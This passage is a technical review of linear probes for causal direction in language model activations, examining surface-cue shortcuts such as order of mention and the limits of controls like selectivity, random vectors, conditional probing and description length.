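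A probe may use surface cues even if the residual stream represents causal direction cleanly. Researchers already knew that probes capture features correlated with their target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that a probe still gave non-zero weight to other features in a setup as favourable as possible to learning only the target's own.

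Removing the noise from the example above shows how this can happen. The real feature alone now classifies every item correctly and puts each one at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But weighting the real feature and the shortcut in the proportion 1 to 2 puts every item at a distance of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, which allows equally confident predictions with smaller weights. Since the usual regularisation term penalises large weights, the fitted probe mixes in the shortcut even though the real feature is sufficient.

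### Chance correlations and regularisation

A probe can also give weight to features that correlate with the label only by accident. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out when this happens for probes that predict a continuous quantity by least squares. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated axes. The weight on one axis $v$ is then

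$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the sample covariance between the activation along $v$ and the target $f$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation and $n$ is the number of examples.

In a finite sample, even an irrelevant axis has some covariance with the target. Without regularisation, the probe divides that covariance by the variance along the axis, so an axis with very little variance can receive a very large weight. Regularisation prevents this by keeping the divisor above $\lambda/n$.

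Emneby and colleagues tested the theory by predicting people's birth years from 4,096 coordinates of Llama-2-7B's activations, using 8,000 prompts. In this case, they could detect overfitting by holding out a fifth of the prompts. The unregularised probe's error was 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the regularised probe's error was almost the same on both (0.27 and 0.28).

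In a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, an unregularised probe had less than a tenth of the regularised probe's error on held-out sequences. Yet changing the activations along the unregularised probe's vector had almost no effect on the model's output. A probe can therefore be accurate on new data by relying on features that the model does not use.

Ding and Zhang already regularise their probe, so the advice to regularise changes little for them, and the theory does not cover logistic probes. Regularisation does not protect against a strong shortcut. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the features' covariances with the target. In the two-feature example with perfect agreement, these covariances are 1 and 2, so the probe vector keeps the same orientation. With 90% agreement, strong regularisation shifts weight back to the shortcut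 and lowers accuracy on random-shortcut items from 0.69 to about 0.55.

### What a model's answers imply about a probe

Most experiments on surface cues in causal text measure the model's answers without fitting a probe, but their results are still relevant to probes. The difference between the model's scores for Yes and No is a linear readout of the last layer, because it is a weighted sum of that layer's coordinates, apart from a rescaling that does not affect its sign. So if a model's answers follow the order in which a text mentions two events, a linear probe at the last layer can recover that order at least as well as the answers do.

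Even when a model answers correctly, its activations may also contain a misleading cue, and a probe may use that cue if it predicts the training labels. A model's robust answers are therefore no evidence that a probe on the same model is robust. We also cannot tell from the model's answers which cue a particular probe learned, because that depends on the data used to fit the probe.

### Order of mention

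Joshi, Saparov and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on order of mention in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on synthetic text about 100 fictional events with names like "event12". The text gave only the order in which events happened. One copy of the model was trained on sentences that named the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), and another on sentences that expressed the same temporal relation but named the later event first ("Y followed X").

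The researchers then took pairs in which X caused Y and compared the probabilities of three options: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither. They phrased the causal options in either the active voice or the passive, which reverses the order of the names ("Y is caused by X").

| Order in fine-tuning | Chose "X causes Y", test names X first | Chose "X causes Y", test names Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 92.59% | 1.85% |
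| Y first | 0% | 100% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The models' answers depended almost entirely on whether the test sentence used the same order as the training sentences. The pattern held when Joshi and colleagues replaced the causal wording with phrases such as "X is related to Y". Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did no better.

The scoring method may explain part of this result. Joshi and colleagues scored each option by the probability of the event name at its end. A model that had only learned that "event7" tends to come after "event3" would produce the same table without representing causes at all. The models also had to recall facts from fine-tuning, whereas a probe for causal direction usually works on a story in the prompt. The experiment shows that models can rely entirely on order of mention in place of a relation between events, but not that they do so whenever they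 read a story.

Order is also a much weaker cue in ordinary prose. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time, so a probe that always picked the first-mentioned event as the cause would score far below the accuracies discussed here on such passages.

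Benchmark templates can make order of mention a perfect cue for causal direction. Stories such as "zory affects gwet", or chains listed from first cause to last effect, mention every cause before its effect. The forward question then repeats the story's order, and the reverse question inverts it. A probe could separate the two questions by detecting whether the orders match, even if the story's verb were not causal. Order of mention is therefore the most serious alternative explanation for the probe results in Ding and Zhang's main experiment.

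Randomising the order of mention removes this cue, but models can still mistake temporal order for causation. Joshi and colleagues' models relied much less on order of mention when as few as 10% of sentences had the opposite order. With fully random order, however, the models still inferred from "X happened before Y" that X caused Y more often than chance, and the larger models did so more. When the only options were that X causes Y or does not, the 7B model chose the causal one for 71% of pairs.

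This mistake, the post hoc fallacy, is hard to address in probe design because causes come before their effects. A set containing only true cause-effect pairs can't distinguish "which event is the cause" from "which event came first". Separating the two requires pairs in which one event precedes the other without causing it. Joshi and colleagues found that models were less likely to infer causation from temporal order when the fine-tuning text stated some causal links and denied others, but a probe's training set would also need similar examples.

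### Stories that run from effect to cause

A story can also name each effect before its cause while stating every causal link outright. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used such stories to test three models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The story begins with the fundraiser, explains that the wine tasting made it possible, and then introduces the exhibition.

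The researchers generated about 2,500 stories with chains of 4 to 20 events and asked whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. Three graduate students who had not seen the chains reconstructed more than 98% of a random sample of 150, so the stories were clear enough for people.

GPT-4o did very well when the story told events in causal order and much worse when it told them in reverse, especially on long chains. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples helped little. The same pattern appeared in chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims taken from web text, so the effect does not depend on invented sequences of events.

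Accuracy on backward stories did rise by about 50%, to the same level as on forward stories, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal graph and then read the answer off the graph themselves. The improvement disappeared when they gave the model the graph along with the story and asked the question again.

The model can thus work out the links in a backward story, even though its direct answers often get them wrong. This resembles Ding and Zhang's view that a model contains the right direction but does not give it in its answer. But writing out a graph takes many steps, and the model may work out some of the links only as it writes. The state at the end of a direct Yes/No question may contain the right direction, or only the order in which the story presents events. Yamin and colleagues did not examine activations, but a probe on Llama 3.1 8B could settle this for that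 model.

### Familiar causes and effects

Yamin and colleagues also used the CauseNet stories to test the effect of prior belief. They asked the model whether each causal effect would be atypical in the real world and treated the relations it labeled atypical, about 5% of the total, as conflicting with its knowledge. One chain, for example, led from streambank erosion to higher prices. They then compared 100 stories containing such conflicts with 100 without any, all told in causal order so that backward narration could not affect the result.

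| Stories | Pair | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer from extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written sentences | no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written sentences | conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web | no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web | conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Belief shifts the answers here by more than 30 percentage points in both kinds of story. But this kind of belief may not help a probe for causal direction, because believing that two things, such as ear shape and tar deposits, are unrelated gives no way to tell a forward question from a reverse one.

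If the residual stream encodes which of two familiar events causes the other, as with smoking and lung cancer, a probe could combine that information with the order of the names in the question to predict every label on everyday examples. This shortcut is a poor explanation of Ding and Zhang's result, since their probe kept its accuracy on anti-commonsense items.

### Variable names

Yu and Zhou studied the effect of familiar variable names by replacing them with placeholders. Their method, Caliper, changes "smoking" to $X_1$ and "cancer" to $X_2$ but keeps the question's numbers, connectives and word order the same. A model that relies only on the causal structure and probabilities in the question should give the same answers to both versions.

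The evaluation used 500 questions from CLadder's commonsense subset at each of its three levels. It measured average accuracy for five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of question | Original names | Placeholders | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Nine larger models had an average gap of 6.7 points on the intervention questions, so scale does little to remove it. In the smaller models, the gap was largest (10.7 points) on questions about whether a treatment changes an outcome, which are closest to claims like "smoking causes cancer". The gap also varied by topic. It was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but 8.8 points in the opposite direction for water.

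These results suggest that familiar names help models answer, but two of the supporting arguments are weak. Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders do not simply make everything harder, because they found no gap on association questions. But the models were already guessing on those questions, so placeholders could not have lowered their accuracy. Yu and Zhou's check on nonsense items has the same problem. The gap was also near zero there, but two of the five models gave nearly constant answers and the other three scored close to chance.

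Some questions also became hard to understand. In one, the premise still refers to people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about the effect of "$X_2$ coffee", because the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that the method sometimes produces ungrammatical phrases but do not think this explains the gap. The gap is concentrated on topics with strong prior beliefs, which supports their view, but part of the 7.6 points could still come from broken wording.

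The much larger drops on two other benchmarks are weak evidence of shortcuts. On CRASS, whose questions are about hypothetical changes to everyday situations, the smaller models' scores fell by 27.0 points on average. On e-CARE, whose questions are about plausible causes and effects, they fell by 11.1. Both averages exclude Qwen2.5-7B, which always chose the same option. Yu and Zhou had to replace all the nouns in these questions because neither benchmark comes with a formal causal model. A person would use those nouns to judge which effect is plausible, so replacing them removes legitimate evidence along with any shortcut.

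Names matter less to a probe than these gaps might suggest, since the forward and reverse questions about a story contain the same names. A probe that relied on beliefs about particular pairs should fail when placeholders replace the names, but one that detected question format should still succeed, because Caliper keeps the variables in the same order. Success after renaming would therefore be evidence against reliance on familiar pairs, but it would not rule out reliance on question format.

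### Connectives and question templates

Caliper also leaves causal connectives such as "because" and "leads to" in place. A connective shows which event is the cause only when combined with the order of the events. For example, "A leads to B" and "A is due to B" name the events in the same order but express opposite causal directions. If a dataset always named A first and varied the connective, a probe could score perfectly by learning to detect "due to". If the dataset always used "leads to", the probe could rely on order alone. The probe would have to combine the two cues only if the dataset varied them independently.

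Whole question templates can become cues in the same way. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) give an example in which the monsoon season causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams. A model should therefore answer No when asked whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams, and Yes when asked whether the monsoon causes both. If every set of events had this structure, each template would always have the same answer, and a model could answer correctly from the template alone.

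They therefore added events for which the answers to the two templates are reversed, along with a second phrasing of each question. They also split each pair between training and test data, so each test question has a similar training question with the same events and the opposite answer. Copying the answer from the most similar training question then gives the wrong answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the answers alone and tested it on three sets of 1,000 questions. Its scores barely changed, from 52.9%, 61.2% and 62.9% before training to 52.4%, 63.9% and 65.5% after. Adding written reasoning to the training data raised the scores to 89.2%, 69.0% and 85.6%.

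Scores of 52% to 66% suggest that semantic similarity was at most one influence among several, although Wang, Zhu and Li attribute the low scores to reliance on it. A model that relied on similarity consistently would score far below chance, like the probe in the two-feature example when the shortcut is reversed. The scores also suggest that the model learned little from training on answers alone that it could apply to the test questions. For probes too, accuracy well below chance on reversed cues is a strong sign of a shortcut. Chance accuracy points to a probe with no usable feature or a mixture of competing ones.

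### Clause order in English and Chinese

The usual order of cause and effect also differs between languages. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared English with Chinese, in which, they write, the cause normally comes first and the reverse order is rare. They wrote 400 three-step chains in both languages. A forward chain reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and its reversed version is "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats". In both versions, the model had to name the final result of the toaster heating.

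| Model | English, forward | English, reversed | Chinese, forward | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

The results for the smallest model in the table fit their account well. Reversing the clauses lowered its score by about 14 points in Chinese and less than 3 in English. Mistral-7B shows a weaker version of the same pattern. However, the three larger Qwen models did slightly better on reversed chains in both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim that models rigidly apply the usual Chinese order to unusual sentences.

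The researchers support that claim with measurements of attention, mainly in the 1.8B model. In reversed Chinese chains, the model attended disproportionately to the effect at the start of the sentence. It also attended more to the connectives "once" and "if" in Chinese, and to "then" and "therefore" in English. These measurements show which positions a model draws on but not what information it takes from them, so they cannot establish that the model treated the first clause as the cause.

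They also compared the hidden states at the last token of each chain, using only items the model had answered correctly. The forward and reversed versions in Chinese were the least alike in the middle layers, and all versions became fairly similar in the final ones. This suggests that clause order affects the residual stream even when the answer is right. However, the comparison exaggerates the effect because the two versions end in different words ("spreads" and "heats" in the English example), which would make the vectors differ anyway.

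The larger models' steady accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a probe on them would not depend on clause order. Translating the test items would not reveal this dependence either, because the forward chains put the cause first in both English and Chinese. A probe that had learned only clause order in English could be just as accurate in Chinese and would fail only on the reversed chains.

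## Controls on the probe itself

Researchers can test what a probe has learned by changing the text, for example by reversing the clauses of a story. It is easier to keep the prompts and change the probe, by giving it meaningless labels, feeding it something other than the model's activations, or replacing its fitted vector with a random one. Ding and Zhang's probe passed several controls of this kind, but a probe that detected only the order of the names in the question would have passed them too.

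### Fitting arbitrary labels

Ding and Zhang's main probe can fit almost any labels because it is trained on only 160 prompts, while each Qwen2.5-7B activation has 3,584 coordinates. To output exactly +1 or −1 on every prompt, the probe must satisfy only 160 linear equations with 3,585 unknowns (the weights and the constant).

Thomas Cover counted the possibilities exactly in 1965. For $m$ points in $n$ dimensions and a boundary through the origin, his theorem, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, gives the number of labellings that a linear classifier can produce as

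$$2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

The points must be in general position, which means that any $n$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. If a boundary that produces the existing labels can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so that labelling extends to two labellings. Otherwise it extends to only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, which gives a recursion whose solution is the sum above.

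A probe with a constant term behaves like one without it in one more dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains. For 160 prompts and $d$ coordinates, the share of all $2^{160}$ labellings that a probe can fit perfectly is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2^{159}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{159}{k},$$

which is also the probability of at most $d$ heads in 159 tosses of a fair coin. With 40 coordinates the share is less than one in a billion. It is exactly half with 79 coordinates, and from 159 coordinates upward the probe can fit every labelling. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, has 896.

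The count is lower when the points are not in general position (*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, 2026). The extreme case is layer 0, where prompts that end in the same token have identical activations.

Held-out accuracy is better evidence than training accuracy, because a probe that has fitted random labels does no better than chance on prompts unrelated to its training data. But test prompts often share words with the training prompts, and a probe with spare capacity can memorise a label for each word.

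### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them on new sentences only by identifying the word and applying the tag it learned for that word in training.

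A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real task alone would not have shown that the more flexible probe could learn random tags almost as well as real ones.

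A probe usually cannot reach perfect accuracy on a control task, because words that never occurred in training have random tags that cannot be predicted better than chance. The ceiling is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table reaches this ceiling without any learned weights, by returning the stored tag for a word seen in training and the most common tag for a new one.

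### One random bit per pair

Ding and Zhang's control task assigns a random bit to each pair of events, and the forward and reverse questions about that pair share it. They trained the control probe on commonsense items and tested it on anti-commonsense items, like the real probe, and repeated this with 20 random assignments. For Qwen2.5-7B at layer 8, the real probe scored 0.994 and the control probe averaged 0.680, so

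$$\text{selectivity} = 0.994 - 0.680 = 0.314.$$

Selectivity ranged from 0.302 to 0.361 across all eleven models, including the two base versions. No control run did as well as the real probe. Ding and Zhang report this as a $p$-value of zero, but with 20 runs, we can conclude only that $p$ is below about 0.05.

They use this result to answer the worry that the probe is expressive enough to memorise anything. Their own numbers suggest that it memorises very well. Only 13 of the 31 pairs occur in both the training and test sets. If the 31 are the pairs in the test set, with the questions spread evenly over them, the ceiling for the control task is

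$$\frac{13}{31}\times 1 + \frac{18}{31}\times\frac12 \approx 0.71.$$

Even a probe that remembered every familiar pair perfectly would score only about 0.71 on the control task, so selectivity could hardly have come out below $0.994-0.71\approx0.28$. The control probe scored 0.680, which corresponds to about 93% accuracy on the familiar pairs and guessing on the new ones. Most of the reported selectivity of 0.314 therefore reflects how many test pairs were new, and very little reflects any limit on the probe's memory.

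This control measures how well a probe can memorise a single answer for each pair. The result does not cast doubt on the real score, because each pair has one forward and one reverse question, and a probe using this shortcut would get exactly half of the real labels right.

A probe might still memorise pairs in order, learning that "smoking, then cancer" means forward and "cancer, then smoking" means reverse. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use a control for properties of two-word sequences that would detect this: they assign a random label to each ordered pair of previous and current word. The equivalent here would be to give each pair's forward and reverse questions random labels that are either independent or opposite. Even without this control, memorisation could explain accuracy only up to about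 0.71, because a lookup table of ordered pairs would also have to guess on the 18 new pairs.

The control cannot detect a probe that relies on question order. Suppose the activations encoded only whether the question names the two events in the same order as the story, and this always matched the real label. The real probe would be perfectly accurate, while the control probe would be at chance because both orders of a pair have the same random bit. Selectivity would be 0.5, the highest possible value and well above any that Ding and Zhang report.

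The table caption appropriately describes the control only as a check on event-pair shortcuts, and adds that other lexical and template shortcuts may remain. The main text instead describes a probe trained on "randomly shuffled labels", which would be a different control. Shuffling makes each prompt's label unrelated to the labels of other prompts about the same pair, so memorising labels would not help on new prompts. The expected held-out accuracy would be 0.5 for any probe, and an average of 0.680 would be very hard to explain.

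Shuffled labels help find mistakes, such as copies of test prompts in the training set. They also show how much accuracy varies by chance, which is about four percentage points either way for 160 independent test prompts. But they don't identify which property of the prompts the probe uses.

The two controls often get confused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks as random labels on inputs and omits the requirement that each word keep the same label throughout. It also takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property, but the example of activations that contain only question order shows that selectivity can be high when the property is absent.

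### What a control score measures

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe itself could learn them, but accuracy on these tasks also depends on the activations. A probe can recall a word's label only if the word is easy to identify from the activation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially for three probing methods when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one.

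Ding and Zhang's control score is therefore also informative about the model. A linear probe can identify which pair of events the question concerns from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after only eight blocks, so the information required for any shortcut based on familiar names is available there.

Pimentel and colleagues object more generally to treating memorisation as a fault, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. They recommend always choosing the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations carry about the label. That estimate is of little interest for causal direction, because the story in the prompt already contains the information.

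Subtracting a control score also makes sense only when the control is a fair comparison. Jin and Rinard derive conditions under which the difference between a real task and a baseline task reflects something the model learned. Roughly, the baseline must be at least as easy as the real task. Their proof concerns models trained on alternative versions of the world, so it does not apply directly to random bits. The intuition still carries over, and the random-bit control is not an easy task, because the expected score on it cannot exceed 0.71.

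### Random vectors

Ding and Zhang also compare the probe vector with vectors drawn uniformly from all directions in activation space. This Haar baseline has an accuracy between 0.548 and 0.659 across the nine instruction-tuned models. The probe is far more accurate, so its success depends on the particular vector learned in training.

Why do random vectors beat 0.5 at all? Let the average activations for forward and reverse questions lie at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ from their midpoint, and let $S$ be the variance around those averages, summed over all coordinates. A random vector in $d$ dimensions picks up roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of the length of $\mu$. It also picks up roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of the total spread $\sqrt S$, so the number of dimensions cancels. If the variation is normal and evenly spread over many coordinates, and each random vector points whichever way gives the better score, the expected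 accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt S}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.548 and 0.659 implies that the difference between forward and reverse questions accounts for about 2% and 23% of the variation in the activations. These are rough estimates, because the variance in real activations is often concentrated in a few coordinates. Still, they suggest the contrast is large enough for even a random vector to pick up some of it. Either a basic cue such as word order or a representation of causal direction could produce such a contrast.

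A random vector is also a weak baseline because it is chosen without using the labels. A vector that tracks either causal direction or any shortcut correlated with the label easily outperforms it.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A more demanding comparison is with a classifier trained only on the words of the prompt, without the language model. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has done anything with those words. Ding and Zhang report no such baseline. Which shortcuts it would catch depends on what information about the prompt the classifier is given.

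The simplest control is a classifier that uses only word counts. It would detect a dataset in which, say, "because" appears mostly in prompts with one label. But the forward and reverse questions about a story contain the same words, so this classifier scores exactly 0.5 on them. That score follows from the design and doesn't rule out shortcuts based on word order.

Counting two- and three-word sequences restores some of the word order. A classifier could then distinguish "does smoking" from "does cancer", but this would not help with events missing from its training data. A small neural network that reads the whole word sequence could in principle learn to compare the order of the names in the question with their order in the story. It might well fail to learn this from 160 training prompts, but that would not show that the cue was absent.

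The most useful text-only baseline for causal direction is probably a rule that needs no training. It answers "forward" if the story and the question mention the two events in the same order. If this rule scored near 1.0 on the 160 test prompts, the probe's 0.994 would not be evidence that it detects anything beyond order. If the rule scored near 0.5, this shortcut could not explain the probe's result.

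A classifier trained on the word embeddings of the two events, joined in the order the question names them, could learn that some things, such as smoking or a vaccine, are typically causes and others, such as death, are typically effects. The anti-commonsense items do not fully remove this cue. By Vamosi's account, CLadder replaced only one variable per story, so the other variables keep their usual roles. In the 13 pairs that occur in both sets, the replacement presumably affected neither event in the question.

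Pimentel and colleagues showed how much weaker a probing result can look against such a baseline. They compared activations from BERT, a language model released in 2018, with fastText embeddings, which are the same for a word in every context. For English parts of speech, BERT reduced the uncertainty about each tag from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, its advantage was at most about 12%.

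A text-only baseline must be able to use the suspected cue but not to infer the causal direction from the story's meaning. The activations are computed from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could infer the direction without a shortcut, and its success would not reveal one. This is another reason to prefer a simple rule.

### Untrained models

Another control is to keep the architecture and the probe but randomize the network's weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about causes, so anything the probe can read from it comes from the input and the way the architecture mixes tokens.

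Hewitt and Liang included such a baseline, keeping ELMo's word embeddings and putting an untrained network on top. Linear probes for parts of speech gave the following results.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second trained layer is hardly more accurate than one on random weights. The two probes differ more on random tags, because words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on that layer must rely more on what ELMo computed from context.

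In this table, the untrained layers made random tags easier to learn, whereas the random model in *Probing via Prompting* made them harder. This may be partly because Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word embeddings. A study using this control should therefore specify which parts of the model it randomised.

Ding and Zhang do not report a probe on an untrained model. Their "base-model control" does not replace one, because the base version of Qwen2.5-7B is already pretrained, and pretraining could have produced either a representation of causal direction or a detector of word order.

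An untrained model would probably miss the order shortcut as well. To compare the order of names in the question with their order in the story, a network has to match each name in the question with its earlier occurrence. Trained transformers are good at this, but a network with random weights is unlikely to do it reliably. Chance accuracy on an untrained model would therefore show that the probe depends on something learned, which could still be a comparison of word order.

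### Information beyond a baseline

Comparing two accuracies does not reveal whether the probe and the baseline succeed for the same reason. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by measuring what the activations add to the baseline. If $Y$ is the label, $B$ the baseline information and $R$ the activation, the quantity of interest is

$$H(Y\mid B)-H(Y\mid B,R),$$

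where each $H$ is the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain when the best probe of the chosen kind uses the information after the bar. In their case study, $B$ was a word embedding that ignores context. After conditioning on it, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

For causal direction, $B$ could be a single bit that records whether the question and the story name the events in the same order. If $B$ always agrees with the label, as the shortcut does in one version of the earlier two-feature example, $H(Y\mid B)$ is zero and the activation can't add any information about the label. The method then correctly returns no evidence either way, whereas an ordinary probe would return 0.994. If $B$ agrees with the label in 90% of prompts, 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain, and a probe that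 tracks causal direction could remove them.

Conditional probing can account only for shortcuts that the researcher includes in $B$. It also needs prompts on which the shortcut and the label disagree, and if the dataset has none, no analysis can supply them.

### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how much data a probe needed or how complex it had to be. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for both by using the probe to compress the labels and counting the fewest bits needed to send them to someone who already has the activations.

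In the version that is easiest to compute, she sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. With $K$ classes and block boundaries $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total cost is

$$t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

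where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A label costs little if the probe already gives it a high probability.

Sending 160 yes/no labels takes 160 bits without compression. Suppose the first 20 are sent uncompressed, and a probe trained on them gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 from then on. The remaining 140 labels then take about 0.07 bits each, for a total of about 30 bits. If the labels are random and the probe has nothing to memorise, compression should save nothing on average.

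Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a flexible probe with two hidden layers. The description lengths here come from a related version of the code and also include the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
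| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbit | 612 kbit |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity would be negative. The random tags still took over 60% more bits to describe than the real tags, because the probe had to store a separate fact for each word. At layer 1 they took more than five times as many bits.

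The method is therefore good at exposing memorisation. But a simple shortcut also gives a short description, because a probe needs few examples to find it. In the two-feature example, the shortcut is twice as strong as the real feature, so a probe could learn it from fewer prompts. A short description length for forward and reverse questions would show that the label follows a simple rule in activation space, but that rule could be based on word order.

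### Masking the names

Ding and Zhang also tested whether the readout depends on the names of the events by replacing the two candidate events with the placeholders C and E. They report that "pair separation" rose from 0.963 to 1.000, but do not say whether they refitted the probe. If the measure covers the 80 pairs, the increase is three pairs.

Masking the event names removes everything a probe could gain from the identity of the events, including memorised pairs and typical causes and effects. A readout still separates the questions after masking, which is good evidence that it does not need such knowledge. This evidence applies to the original probe only if Ding and Zhang reused it. If they fitted a new one, the result shows only that some linear readout works without the names.

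The placeholders may also have made the task easier. If they follow Ding and Zhang's $c$ and $e$, C comes before E in every forward question and after it in every reverse question. A probe could then ignore the story and detect only which symbol comes first, whereas with real names it usually needs the story to tell which event is which. The rise to 1.000 fits this explanation, but a change of three pairs could also be noise.

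Assigning the placeholders at random would fix part of this. If C stood for the cause in half of the stories and for the effect in the other half, the question alone would no longer reveal the label. A probe could still succeed by comparing the order of the names in the question with their order in the story, since masking preserves both. Removing that cue requires different prompts in which the order of the names does not predict the answer.

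The table below shows which shortcuts each control can detect or rule out. "Order" means that the names appear in the same order in the question and the story.

| Control | Memorised pairs | Typical causes and effects | Order | Accuracy reported by Ding and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | no | no | no | none |
| One random bit per pair | yes, if order is ignored | no | no | 0.639 to 0.692 |
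| Random vectors | no | no | no | 0.548 to 0.659 |
| Word counts | no, always 0.5 on paired questions | no, for the same reason | no | none |
| Embeddings of the two events | yes | yes | no | none |
| Rule comparing question and story order | no | no | yes | none |
| Untrained model | partly | partly | probably not | none |
| Conditional probing | if included in the baseline | if included in the baseline | if included, and if it sometimes disagrees with the label | none |
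| Description length | yes | no | no | none |
| Masked names, fixed placeholders | yes | yes | no, and may make it easier to read | 0.963 before, 1.000 after |
| Masked names, random placeholders | yes | yes | no | none |

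## Questions matched so that surface cues cannot decide

If every story mentions the cause before the effect, no control on the probe can separate causal direction from order of mention, so the prompts have to vary the two independently. One way is to keep the suspected cue fixed while changing the correct label. A probe that relies on the cue then gives the same answer to both prompts and gets one wrong. The other way is to change the cue while keeping the label the same, as Yu and Zhou do when they replace variable names with placeholders.

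Two English sentences can share the frame "so … that" and the same adjective but have opposite causal directions. In "I was so happy that I was freed", being freed causes the happiness, while in "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness causes the crying. For *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024), Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues collected 323 "so … that" sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews and trained simple classifiers on the last layer of Llama 2 to distinguish the constructions. They kept sentences with the same adjective together when splitting the data, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising adjectives.

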